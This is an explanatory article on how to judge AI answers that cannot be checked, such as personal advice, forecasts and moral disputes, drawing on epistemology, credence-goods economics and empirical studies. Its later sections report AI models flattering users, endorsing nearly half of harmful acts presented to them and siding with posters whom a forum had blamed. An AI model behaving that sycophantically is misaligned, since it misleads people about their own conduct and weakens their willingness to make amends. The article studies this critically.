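# AI answers that cannot be checked: personal advice, forecasts and contested questions

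## Which questions leave nothing for the asker to check?

Many answers from AI chatbots are easy to check. A user can run the code, look up the date or add up the figures again. Users can't test an answer this way when they ask whether to leave a marriage, whether house prices will fall next year, or who is right about abortion or nuclear power. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reports in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) that people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of the conversations it sampled.

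A question's ground truth is the known correct answer that anyone could mark a reply against. A question is uncheckable when the asker cannot verify the answer in time to use it, either directly or by checking the smaller claims it rests on. Many hard questions break down into easy ones, so someone who cannot judge a whole tax return can still compare each entry with a receipt. Whether a question is uncheckable also depends on who is asking. A patient may be unable to check a diagnosis that a doctor could confirm in a minute.

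### A proof and a piece of advice

A computer-checked proof is at the opposite extreme. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof, so readers don't need to trust the author. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that usually takes far less time than following the argument. AI systems now take part in such work on very hard problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement with consequences for the prime numbers.

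Suppose someone asks the same system, "Should I take this job in another city?" No program can check the reply, because nobody can write down in advance what a right decision would have to satisfy. The source of the answer now matters a great deal, though it hardly mattered for the proof. AI systems also do better on tasks whose results can be checked, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones.

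### Four obstacles to checking

The outcome of a forecast comes too late for the asker to check the answer before acting on it. Someone choosing a mortgage wants to know where interest rates will be in three years but has to sign this month. Because outcomes do eventually become known, other people can score the record of a forecaster who has answered hundreds of earlier questions.

The asker can't fully check personal advice even after acting on it, because they see the result of only one option. A person who moves to another city never learns what staying would have been like. If the first year goes badly, a year at home might still have been worse. Researchers can study a group by randomly choosing who receives an option and comparing them with those who don't, but the average difference doesn't show how any one person would have fared otherwise.

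On some questions the specialists themselves disagree about the facts. Economists have argued for decades over how many jobs, if any, a higher minimum wage destroys. The question has a true answer, and more research may establish it, but for now an asker who consults three professors may find only that they disagree.

Other disputes are about values. Two people can agree on how many dying patients ask a doctor for a lethal drug, how much pain they are in and how often relatives pressure them, and still disagree about whether the law should let doctors provide one, because one gives more weight to self-determination and the other to protecting life. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers, and even if they do, the asker has no agreed place to look them up. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree about the facts, the values or both.

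Several of these obstacles can easily apply to one question. Whether a country should build new nuclear power stations, for example, depends on a forecast of building costs, a comparison with the power supply the country would otherwise have, a scientific dispute about the harm from very low doses of radiation, and what people alive now owe to those who will inherit the waste. A perfect forecast of the costs would not resolve the other three.

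### Choosing between experts

People who cannot check a claim usually try to check its source instead. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) put this problem in the form many philosophers now discuss, in which two experts contradict each other and a layperson, the "novice", has to decide which to believe. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with what the scientist already knows, but the novice has no opinions on the subject or too little confidence in them to do the same.

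Goldman divides what an expert says into exoteric statements, whose truth an outsider may be able to establish, and esoteric statements, whose truth only people inside the field can establish. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. If someone's esoteric statements repeatedly turn out true once they become exoteric, a novice can reasonably infer that this person knows something, without learning what it is or how it works.

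Such a track record is perhaps the best of five kinds of evidence that Goldman thinks a novice might use. The others are the experts' arguments, the agreement of further experts, credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field, and signs of interest or bias. On the last, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

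Some of this evidence is weaker when the adviser is a chatbot. Goldman allows that a speaker who answers objections quickly and smoothly may know the subject better, but warns that practised debaters can fake this. A chatbot is fluent on nearly every subject, including those it gets wrong, so its user can infer very little from a smooth answer.

Agreement needs care too, and here Goldman offers a short piece of probability theory. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H, and the novice then learns that expert Y believes it as well. Y's agreement should raise the novice's confidence only if

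P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A disciple who repeats whatever the master holds will agree whether the master is right or wrong, so the disciple's support adds no evidence, and neither does that of a thousand more disciples. The same is true of a less loyal follower who agrees 80% of the time either way. If the follower agrees 80% of the time when the master is right and 40% when the master is wrong, the agreement doubles the odds that the master is right. The same reasoning applies to someone who asks three chatbots a question and gets the same answer from each. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake in that text could make the chatbots agree just as a truth could.

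Goldman's scheme suits forecasts, because novices can check them on a known date. It is less suited to disputes about values, since Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of truths and can apply them to new questions, and people who disagree about euthanasia may also disagree about whether such truths exist. The scheme is also hard to apply to personal advice. Goldman argues that a novice can recognise a good repairer by watching a broken air-conditioning system return to working order faster than untreated systems do, but a person deciding about a job or a marriage has no such comparison.

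### Credence goods

Economists have studied a similar difficulty in markets. Shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them, and they can judge a wine by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added a third kind of good, credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repairs and medical treatments are the usual examples. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that the customer can tell afterwards whether the service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

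This complicates Goldman's example of the repairer. A customer whose car runs again after the garage replaces the engine knows that the repair worked, but not whether a small adjustment would have worked equally well. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the driver would not notice the difference. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Patients who could judge the need for surgery apparently had less of it, though other differences between doctors and everyone else could also explain the gap.

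Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, extends the idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A consumer who relies on one as a source of expert knowledge is dealing with an expert whom the consumer cannot adequately evaluate. Erlei's experiments use a simple market that shows what the missing check can cost:

- A customer has a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and does not know which. A solution is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved problem is worth nothing.
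- The expert knows which problem it is. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only the small problem, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both.
- A customer who stays away keeps 1.6.

If no rule restrains them, purely selfish experts always give the cheap treatment. Customers foresee this and expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − p from a visit at price p, so they come only if p is at most 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, and competition pushes them down to 3. The customer then gains 2 on average and the expert gains 1, for a total of 3. Honest treatment would have created 10 minus an average cost of 4, or 6, so half the possible value is lost.

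People did better than this theory predicts because many human experts were more honest than pure self-interest would make them, and customers trusted them more. When language models played both experts and customers, and no rule made experts liable for leaving a problem unsolved, no transaction succeeded because the experts set high prices and the customers stayed away.

Liability also mattered most in an earlier experiment with 936 human participants. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) found that obliging sellers to solve the customer's problem made markets much more efficient, while letting customers verify which service they had received had little effect. A liability rule needs an outcome that both sides can recognise as success, such as a car that runs, and a move to another city seldom provides one.

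The comparison with garages holds only in part. In Darby and Karni's problem, the expert knows more than the customer, and the same seller both diagnoses the fault and repairs it. A chatbot that recommends a job usually has nothing to sell at the end of the conversation, so it lacks the seller's motive to recommend an expensive repair. But its user faces the same gap in what they can observe as the garage's customer.

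### The job in another city

Suppose someone who lives near their parents and visits them every Sunday has a job offer from a firm 300 kilometres away. A chatbot compares the two jobs and recommends the move.

| | Present job | New job | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, per year | 52,000 | 60,000 | Contract |
| Rent, per month | 1,100 | 1,500 | Listings |
| Commute, each way | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | Map or trial run |

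The person can confirm every figure in an hour. The new job pays 8,000 more a year and rent costs 4,800 more, which leaves 3,200 before tax. The shorter commute saves 220 hours over 220 working days. If the person values an hour of free time at 10, that is worth another 2,200, for a total gain of 5,400 a year.

The table leaves out the value of Sundays with parents. On these figures, someone who would give up 3,000 a year to stay near their parents should move, and someone who would give up 8,000 should stay, even though the contract, listings and map are the same for both. No document records how much a person would give up, and they may not know it themselves until after a winter in the new city. The value of 10 for an hour was also a guess at a personal preference, although it looked like part of the arithmetic.

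The column for the present job describes that job only as it is today. The employer might offer a promotion in the spring, or close the office. Whichever job the person chooses, the column for the other will always be an estimate. The chatbot's advice can therefore be wrong even if every fact in it is true. It can also be right despite a small error, such as a rent figure off by 50 a month, that wouldn't change the recommendation. Checking the facts is worthwhile because it catches careless and invented claims, but it doesn't settle whether the advice is right.

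### How chat models learn from ratings

Much of a chat model's training relies on people's opinions of its replies, so users cannot assume that the developer has tested the answers they cannot check themselves. Developers show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to build a reward model, which scores replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. They then adjust the chat model to earn higher scores through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. In coding and mathematics, an automatic check of the solution can supply the reward, but the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. A rater who reads two replies about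 the job in another city has no contract, no parents to visit and no news of how the move went, so the rating records only which reply seemed better.

A reply can seem better because it agrees with the person who asked. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or validate users more than the case warrants. Anthropic gives the example of telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". If raters like agreement, training on their choices will reward it.

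Developers also use AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers, for some of the rating. To train newer versions of Claude on relationship advice, Anthropic had the model write two replies to each invented situation, and a separate copy of Claude graded them by how well they followed the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour. This is cheaper than human rating and applies one standard to every reply. The grade still measures agreement with the principles, and the judge has no more information than a human rater about how anyone's decision turned out. Current models also have difficulty judging arguments that have no answer key. Newsroom America reports that they fell short of human performance when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had them score philosophical arguments.

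## What can "reliable" mean when no answer can be marked right or wrong?

In everyday speech, a reliable source is one whose answers are mostly true. Goldman, the philosopher who compared ways of choosing between experts, also built a theory of justified belief on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that under this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high share of true beliefs. Eyesight and memory usually qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't. Goldman doesn't give an exact share, but it must be well above half.

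Even when answers can be checked, someone has to decide which ones to count towards a success rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem. When Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and concludes that there is a maple tree outside, the process could be described as "vision" or "recognising maples in good light", and each has its own success rate. Similarly, a chatbot's reply about severance pay could be counted among all its answers, its answers about law, or its answers about one country's employment law. It might get 95% right in general and 60% right on that country's law, and the lower figure would matter more to someone who had just lost their job. Success rates also change over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, and developers replace their models so often that a good record may belong to a model no longer in use.

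### Where a truth is hidden and where there may be none

Researchers can calculate the share of an AI's answers that are true only for questions that have true answers. Forecasting questions and disputed questions of fact have them, even if researchers never find some of them. Personal advice involves both facts and values. If someone is choosing between two cities, what life in each would be like is largely a matter of fact, but the value of Sundays with their parents depends on what they care about.

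In disputes about values, what "reliable" can mean depends on what morality is. Moral realists believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's beliefs or preferences, so "Is eating meat wrong?" has a true answer, just as "Where is Tartu?" does. Emotivists think moral statements express feelings, so there is nothing for an answer to get right. Constructivists, as Davia and Palmira describe them in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, think moral claims are true because of what follows from a person's practical commitments. Some constructivists conclude that the truth can differ from person to person. Others, such as Christine Korsgaard, think everyone who acts at all shares certain commitments, so some answers are the same for everybody.

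People who want to assess an AI's answers need standards they can use before philosophers settle this. Some standards test indirectly for a truth that can't be observed, and others don't require one. Each is useful, but a bad answer can meet any of them.

### Calibration

Nobody can mark a single forecast of an 80% chance of rain right or wrong, because it allows for both a wet day and a dry one, but a long run of forecasts can be checked for calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, under which a weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated over a year if it rained on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and so on for every probability. Calibration can also apply to disputed facts if research later settles enough of them. It can't apply to disputes about values, because no later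 event shows whether euthanasia was wrong.

A perfectly calibrated source can still be nearly useless. Goldman imagines a person who is right about 70% of the time and gives every opinion a probability of 70%. Suppose 70 out of 100 claims are true. Ann gives every claim a probability of 70%. Ben gives 90% to 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 50% to the rest, of which 25 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben helps anyone decide which claims to act on.

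The Brier score shows the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over all the questions, so lower is better:

- Ann: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21
- Ben: 0.5 × [0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)²] + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17

Philosophers have objected to the Brier score because a source giving only middling probabilities can never score very well, even when the evidence supports nothing stronger. Someone who glimpses what may be a horse in the dark might reasonably be 60% confident that it is one, and will score 0.16 if it is a horse and 0.36 if it isn't. A Brier score therefore means little without other forecasters' scores on the same questions for comparison.

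### Agreement with experts

An assessor can also count how often a chatbot's answers match those of specialists. This works best for factual questions when most specialists agree but a layperson can't follow their reasoning. If specialists are evenly split, a chatbot will agree with about half of them whichever side it takes.

Experts can also agree with each other and be wrong. Many physicians in 1800 believed that bleeding helped patients with a fever, and an adviser who always agreed with them would have recommended it.

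A high rate of agreement may also hide a poor grasp of the subject. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), a study of moral competence in language models, compares this to a system that copies people's arithmetic so well that it copies their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. It also describes tests that Albrecht and colleagues published in 2022, in which language models scored better than humans on collections of ethical questions but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. The researchers could even reverse a model's verdict by rewording the question without changing anything morally relevant. These results show that a high agreement score can coexist with gross errors, but the models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how often current ones fail.

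### Consistency between answers

A consistency check tests whether answers to related questions fit together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a general method. A tester finds questions that people can verify are related in a way that constrains their true answers, even if those answers are unknown, and then checks whether the model's answers meet the same constraint. If a chatbot gives a mayor a 60% chance of re-election and, asked separately, a 55% chance of losing office, we can tell before the election that at least one figure is wrong, because the two can't add up to more than 100%. Researchers can measure how bad such a conflict is by how much a bettor could profit from it.

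Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A chatbot that gives the mayor a 95% chance of winning and a 5% chance of losing is consistent, even if the mayor is about to lose heavily. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined an extreme case of self-checking, in which Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, though nothing she did could have exposed a fault. Asking a chatbot whether its last answer was sound is a slightly better test, since the chatbot may contradict itself, but a confident "yes" adds very little evidence that the answer was sound.

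Consistency is useful even where there may be no truth to find. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. If a chatbot tells one person that breaking a promise was wrong and tells another in the same situation that it was fine, its advice depends on something other than the situation. But consistent advice can still be terrible, as when an adviser always puts the interests of one ethnic group above everyone else's.

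### Fair representation

An assessor can judge an answer to a contested question without deciding who is right, by checking whether it describes each position as its holders would, with its best arguments and at similar depth. Researchers have developed scores for this kind of even-handedness. The standard suits disputes about values, and disputes about facts when specialists really are divided.

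Giving both sides equal space is misleading when the evidence points one way. Suppose a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism and receives two equally careful pages, one for each answer. Each camp might accept its page as accurate, but the parent would be badly misled, because large studies have found no link. A fair summary can also leave the asker no closer to a decision. Someone who has to decide tonight whether doctors should switch off a relative's ventilator may already know the arguments on both sides.

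### The asker's own aims and later judgement

Personal advice can be good for one person and bad for another, so one way to judge it is by how well it fits the aims of the person who asked. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, describes a person who asks a priest whether to lie to their parents, who want to know if they were good parents. The person already believes that lying is wrong and that children should honour their parents. The priest acts as "a sort of moral calculator", weighing the person's own values against each other without adding new ones. A chatbot could do the same for someone choosing between a higher salary and Sundays with family.

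The aims may be bad, though. If someone selling a car cares only about the price, the advice that best fits their aims may be to hide a fault in the brakes. Aims can also rest on mistakes, as when a student wants to become a lawyer because of a television series.

Another standard is the average result in a randomised comparison between people who receive the advice and people who don't. It suits decisions that many people face in a similar form, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom. But averages can hide serious harm. If 90 people out of 100 gain 2 points on a well-being scale and the other 10 lose 10 points, the average is still a gain of 0.8 points. The researchers also have to choose the scale, and a person who cares more about their parents than their income might reject one that gives more weight to income.

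Finally, someone can ask the person a year later whether they still think the advice was good. By then they know more about the consequences, and perhaps about themselves. This test suits personal decisions and may also help with moral ones. But advice can change the person who judges it. A lonely student who gives up his studies and his family to join a sect on a friend's recommendation may be delighted with the advice a year later because the sect has taught him to see it as good.

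Howell describes a case that casts doubt on relying even on one's own moral verdicts from another time. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his moral values and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that view for this reason alone. Howell thinks it is just as odd to adopt a view because one will hold it in the future. A prediction that someone will later approve of a choice is therefore some evidence for it, but doesn't give them the reasons they will have then.

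### Taking a moral view on trust

The oddity in Howell's case is part of a wider debate about deference, which means adopting a view because an adviser holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. People routinely defer about geography and medicine, but many philosophers think something is wrong with deferring about morality, even when the adviser is right.

Alison Hills defended this position in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat, begins to worry about it and asks a trustworthy friend instead of thinking it over. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor could gain a true belief this way, but not moral understanding, which she regards as a set of abilities. According to Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013), someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can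 follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also work from the reasons to the conclusion and back, both in this case and in similar new ones. If Eleanor next wondered about wearing leather, she would have to ask her friend again.

Hills also thinks people deserve full moral credit only when they act for the reasons that make an action right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing but doesn't deserve full credit. She treats this as an ideal that not everyone should try to reach at once. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one may do better not to start. Similarly, children, and adults whose judgement is badly biased, may do best to trust someone else.

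Sarah McGrath used the same unease to raise a problem for moral realism in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are moral facts, and some of them are hard to see, some people should be better at seeing them, and everyone else should be able to rely on these experts as they rely on geographers. Yet moral deference seems suspicious, and moral experts are hard to identify. McGrath attributes this difficulty to people's lack of independent access to the moral facts. They can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but they can check a moral adviser only by doing the moral reasoning themselves.

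This puzzle concerns only what philosophers call pure moral deference. Davia and Palmira see nothing odd in asking a friend who works for a charity which organisation saves the most lives per dollar, because the friend supplies a fact. It also isn't odd for a teacher who is annoyed with a disruptive student to ask a colleague what grade the student's paper deserves. The suspicious case is a man who slaps a colleague at a seminar and whose only defence is that a friend told him it was permissible. Davia and Palmira add that the puzzle also troubles some philosophers who reject realism, since it arises for any view on which the right answer doesn't depend on who is asked.

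Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that there is no special problem with relying on other people's moral advice, which people do constantly and for good reasons. For example, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. They would gain if the answer were yes, so they sensibly ask a friend who wouldn't. The friend may also be better at telling fair from unfair, as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray. More reflection might make things worse, because the couple could talk themselves out of good advice.

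Sliwa explains the troubling examples in other ways. A man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit is alarming because he didn't already know. Eleanor's mistake is to rely on one person about a controversial question, when an equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Likewise, if some specialists attribute a painting to Monet and others call it a fake, its owner can't settle the matter by picking one of them. Sliwa replies that McGrath's missing check would undermine people's own moral judgement as much as their friends'. Checking another person's arithmetic also relies on some arithmetic.

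Sliwa's reply is convincing for everyday advice. Hills's worry remains, since the couple may know what is fair without being able to say why, but someone who has to decide by Friday may reasonably care more about making the right decision than about understanding why it is right. On controversial questions the two philosophers largely agree in practice, because both would tell Eleanor not to settle the matter on her friend's word.

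### When the adviser is an AI

Hills's position suggests that a chatbot should help people see reasons instead of handing them verdicts. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai develop this idea in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*. You can tell someone that it is raining, or you can point at the window so that they see it. They want moral advisers to do the second, preferably by asking questions as Socrates did. They fear that people who are just given verdicts will lose moral skills, as drivers who always follow GPS lose their sense of direction. An adviser that points things out doesn't have to be trustworthy. In one example, a colleague's running joke that a biologist messed up the statistics in her paper prompts her to think back, and she finds a real mistake.

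Giving reasons for AI advice may not stop people from deferring to it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then made their own judgment. The advice influenced them whether or not it came with an argument.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied more ordinary dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found both equally persuasive. In another of their studies, a chatbot that had just given inappropriate and rambling advice was as persuasive as one that had performed well. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that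 people defer one response at a time, accepting whatever seems good enough. Some participants may instead have thought of their own reasons once they saw a recommendation, which would produce the same results. Either way, the chatbot's poor record didn't make it less persuasive, so participants weren't using the kind of evidence that Goldman thought most useful to novices.

McGrath's problem is harder to solve for a chatbot than for a human adviser. Howell's partial solution for people is to test them on moral questions where one's own judgement is good, then trust them a little beyond that range. This is reasonable with a friend, because someone who is sensible about twenty cases rarely makes a terrible judgement about the next. The older models that Albrecht and colleagues tested lacked this consistency, and a change of wording reversed their verdicts. An assessor would therefore have to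 test a current model on many versions of the same case before extending trust from easy cases to hard ones.

Sliwa's argument is the most favourable to AI advice, because a chatbot has no money at stake in the wedding. But a sycophantic chatbot may lean towards whatever the couple seem to want, repeating their own bias while looking impartial. They could reduce the risk by describing the situation without revealing which side of the family they are on. On controversial questions, Sliwa's argument gives no more support for relying on a chatbot than for relying on Eleanor's friend.

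Someone can also give an AI's answer some weight without adopting it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that even on subjects where AI is more accurate than human experts, people should treat its output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement. In one of Sliwa's examples, a patient who trusts their doctor completely should still refuse if the doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, because the doctor's word is only part of the evidence. The same rule applies to moral advice, and how much weight an answer deserves depends on which standards someone has been able to test it against.

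| Standard | Forecast | Personal advice | Disputed fact | Disputed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden truth | Yes, visible later | About consequences, but only one option is ever seen | Yes, though it may never be found | Philosophers disagree |
| Calibration | Yes | Only for predictions within the advice | If research settles enough cases | No |
| Agreement with experts | Only if the experts have good records | On the facts involved | Where most of the field agrees | No agreed experts |
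| Consistency | Yes, to expose errors | Yes, to expose errors | Yes, to expose errors | Yes, to expose shifting standards |
| Fair representation | Where forecasters differ | Where the choice raises a contested question | Where specialists are divided | Yes |
| Fit with the asker's aims | No | Yes | No | For applying values the asker already holds |
| Average outcomes | No | Yes, for groups | No | No |
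| Later endorsement | No | Yes, if the advice hasn't distorted the judgement | No | As weak evidence |

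## Do people's ratings of AI advice track its quality?

The cheapest way to assess advice is to ask people without expertise in the matter whether it seems good. Developers collect many of these lay ratings, from paid raters and from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. Lay ratings track quality if better advice usually gets higher ratings. To test that, researchers need a second measure of quality, such as specialists' judgements, a broad consensus about who was at fault in a quarrel, or what people did after taking the advice.

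### Replies that take the user's side

Many people ask for advice about quarrels, and they describe only their own side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done. They used three kinds of prompt:

- 3,027 open requests for personal advice that people had also answered
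- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the forum had judged to be the poster's fault
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work

The models sided with the poster in 51% of the conflicts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. Overall, they affirmed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. In a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people approved of the user's action in 39% of their answers to the open requests, and the models did so in about 87%, counting only answers that took a clear stance. These percentages leave out between 57% and 86% of each model's replies, which were neutral or approved only by implication, because human annotators couldn't reliably tell those two apart. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

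Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such replies affect the person who asked. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either reasonable or unreasonable. The table gives the change, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the reply supported the user instead of opposing them.

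| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the AI more after a supportive reply and said they were more likely to use it again. They rated the same reply lower when told it came from an AI than when told it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

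The imagined conflicts are better evidence that people can rate worse advice higher, because the higher-rated reply contradicted a clear consensus. The live chats are harder to interpret because the researchers chose conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case. The opposing model condemned the user regardless, so users who rated it low may have been right. There was also no neutral condition, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues say they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

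### Was the human comparison fair?

Cheng and colleagues took almost all the human answers to their open requests from Reddit, and professional advice columnists wrote only 39 of the 3,027. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit users expect to argue, so the AI may have looked sycophantic only because the people were unusually combative. A friend or a stranger in a private chat might be just as agreeable as a chatbot.

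In one experiment, participants had a chance to win £97 and said how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no advice. Human and AI advisers received similar instructions. An AI model then coded the transcripts using Cheng and colleagues' categories.

The AI affirmed the advisee's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, so the gap isn't limited to Reddit. The human advisers openly challenged the advisee in only about 3% of chats and were neutral in the remaining half. Both affirmation rates include approval by implication, the category on which Cheng and colleagues' annotators had disagreed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

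Participants rated the AI's advice 0.89 standard deviations (d) higher in quality than the human advisers' advice, and rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations higher in trustworthiness. With gaps that large, the average AI adviser scored higher than about four in five human advisers. But the advice made no detectable difference to what people did. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of that size could easily be chance in groups of about 150.

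The recommendations were also nearly the same. When advisers named an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the human average was £35.90. But the AI wrote an average of 525 words per chat, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and it gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions much more often. The high ratings probably reflect this detail more than the AI's agreeableness, since people who talked to the AI and found it more agreeable rated its advice only slightly higher.

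The participants could not see that the advice had shifted towards their own plans. When asked the donation question directly, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation with people who mostly planned to give much less, it suggested much less. There is no correct amount to give, so this could be sycophancy or reasonable tact.

The human advisers in this experiment were ordinary participants with no training and little reason to try hard, so the study compares AI with a stranger's quick opinion. It doesn't show how a good friend or a professional would have done. More than a third of the people advised by a human didn't believe they were talking to one, but the main results were the same without them.

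### Raters who give advice for a living

One response is to use better-qualified raters, such as people whose jobs involve giving advice. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 of them for *When AI Gives Advice*, which used 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each post, the study compared the top-voted comment and another highly rated comment with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Without knowing which replies came from AI, the raters scored each one on effectiveness, clarity, support, fit to the person and other qualities, then ranked all four.

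Both AI models beat the best Reddit comment. Their lead grew when raters had to imagine the person following the advice for several months and rank the replies by long-term benefit. This is some evidence against the worry that people prefer AI advice only because it is pleasant at the time.

That depends, though, on how much the raters knew. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they "may not technically be". The raters came from Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and anyone could take part who reported working as a teacher, human resources worker, career coach, therapist, nutritionist, personal trainer or similar. A therapist may know a good deal about why people fail to keep to a plan, but some of the others, such as recruiters, may know no more than the person asking. The typical rater spent 21 minutes on two posts and eight replies. Raters also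 had to predict which replies would bring the most long-term benefit, and they never learned what happened to anyone. A UK trial has since tested AI advice more directly by measuring the well-being of people who received it.

A second experiment by the same team suggests that presentation accounts for part of the AI's lead. An AI edited the top Reddit comments under instructions to keep the writer's message and change as little as possible. The edited comments scored much better, nearly as well as GPT-4o's, but their average length grew from 113 words to 317. Raters ranked another version last, although the AI had edited it using their own suggestions from the first experiment and kept the comments to about 120 words. Longer replies may contain more useful detail, so the added length wasn't necessarily padding.

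### When lay people and specialists rate the same answers

Comparing AI advice with human advice shows which source people prefer, but not whether they notice when an AI's answer is bad. To test that, researchers need people to rate AI answers that specialists have judged good or bad.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public. A language model answered the same questions, and four physicians graded its answers, 56% of which counted as highly accurate. Lay participants then rated a selection of the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source. They rated the accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' answers, so accuracy may have affected their ratings. But they rated the inaccurate ones about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'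 answers, and were just as willing to follow them.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The AI said surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Its cautious tone would reassure many readers, and nothing in its wording shows that the operation is the wrong kind of treatment.

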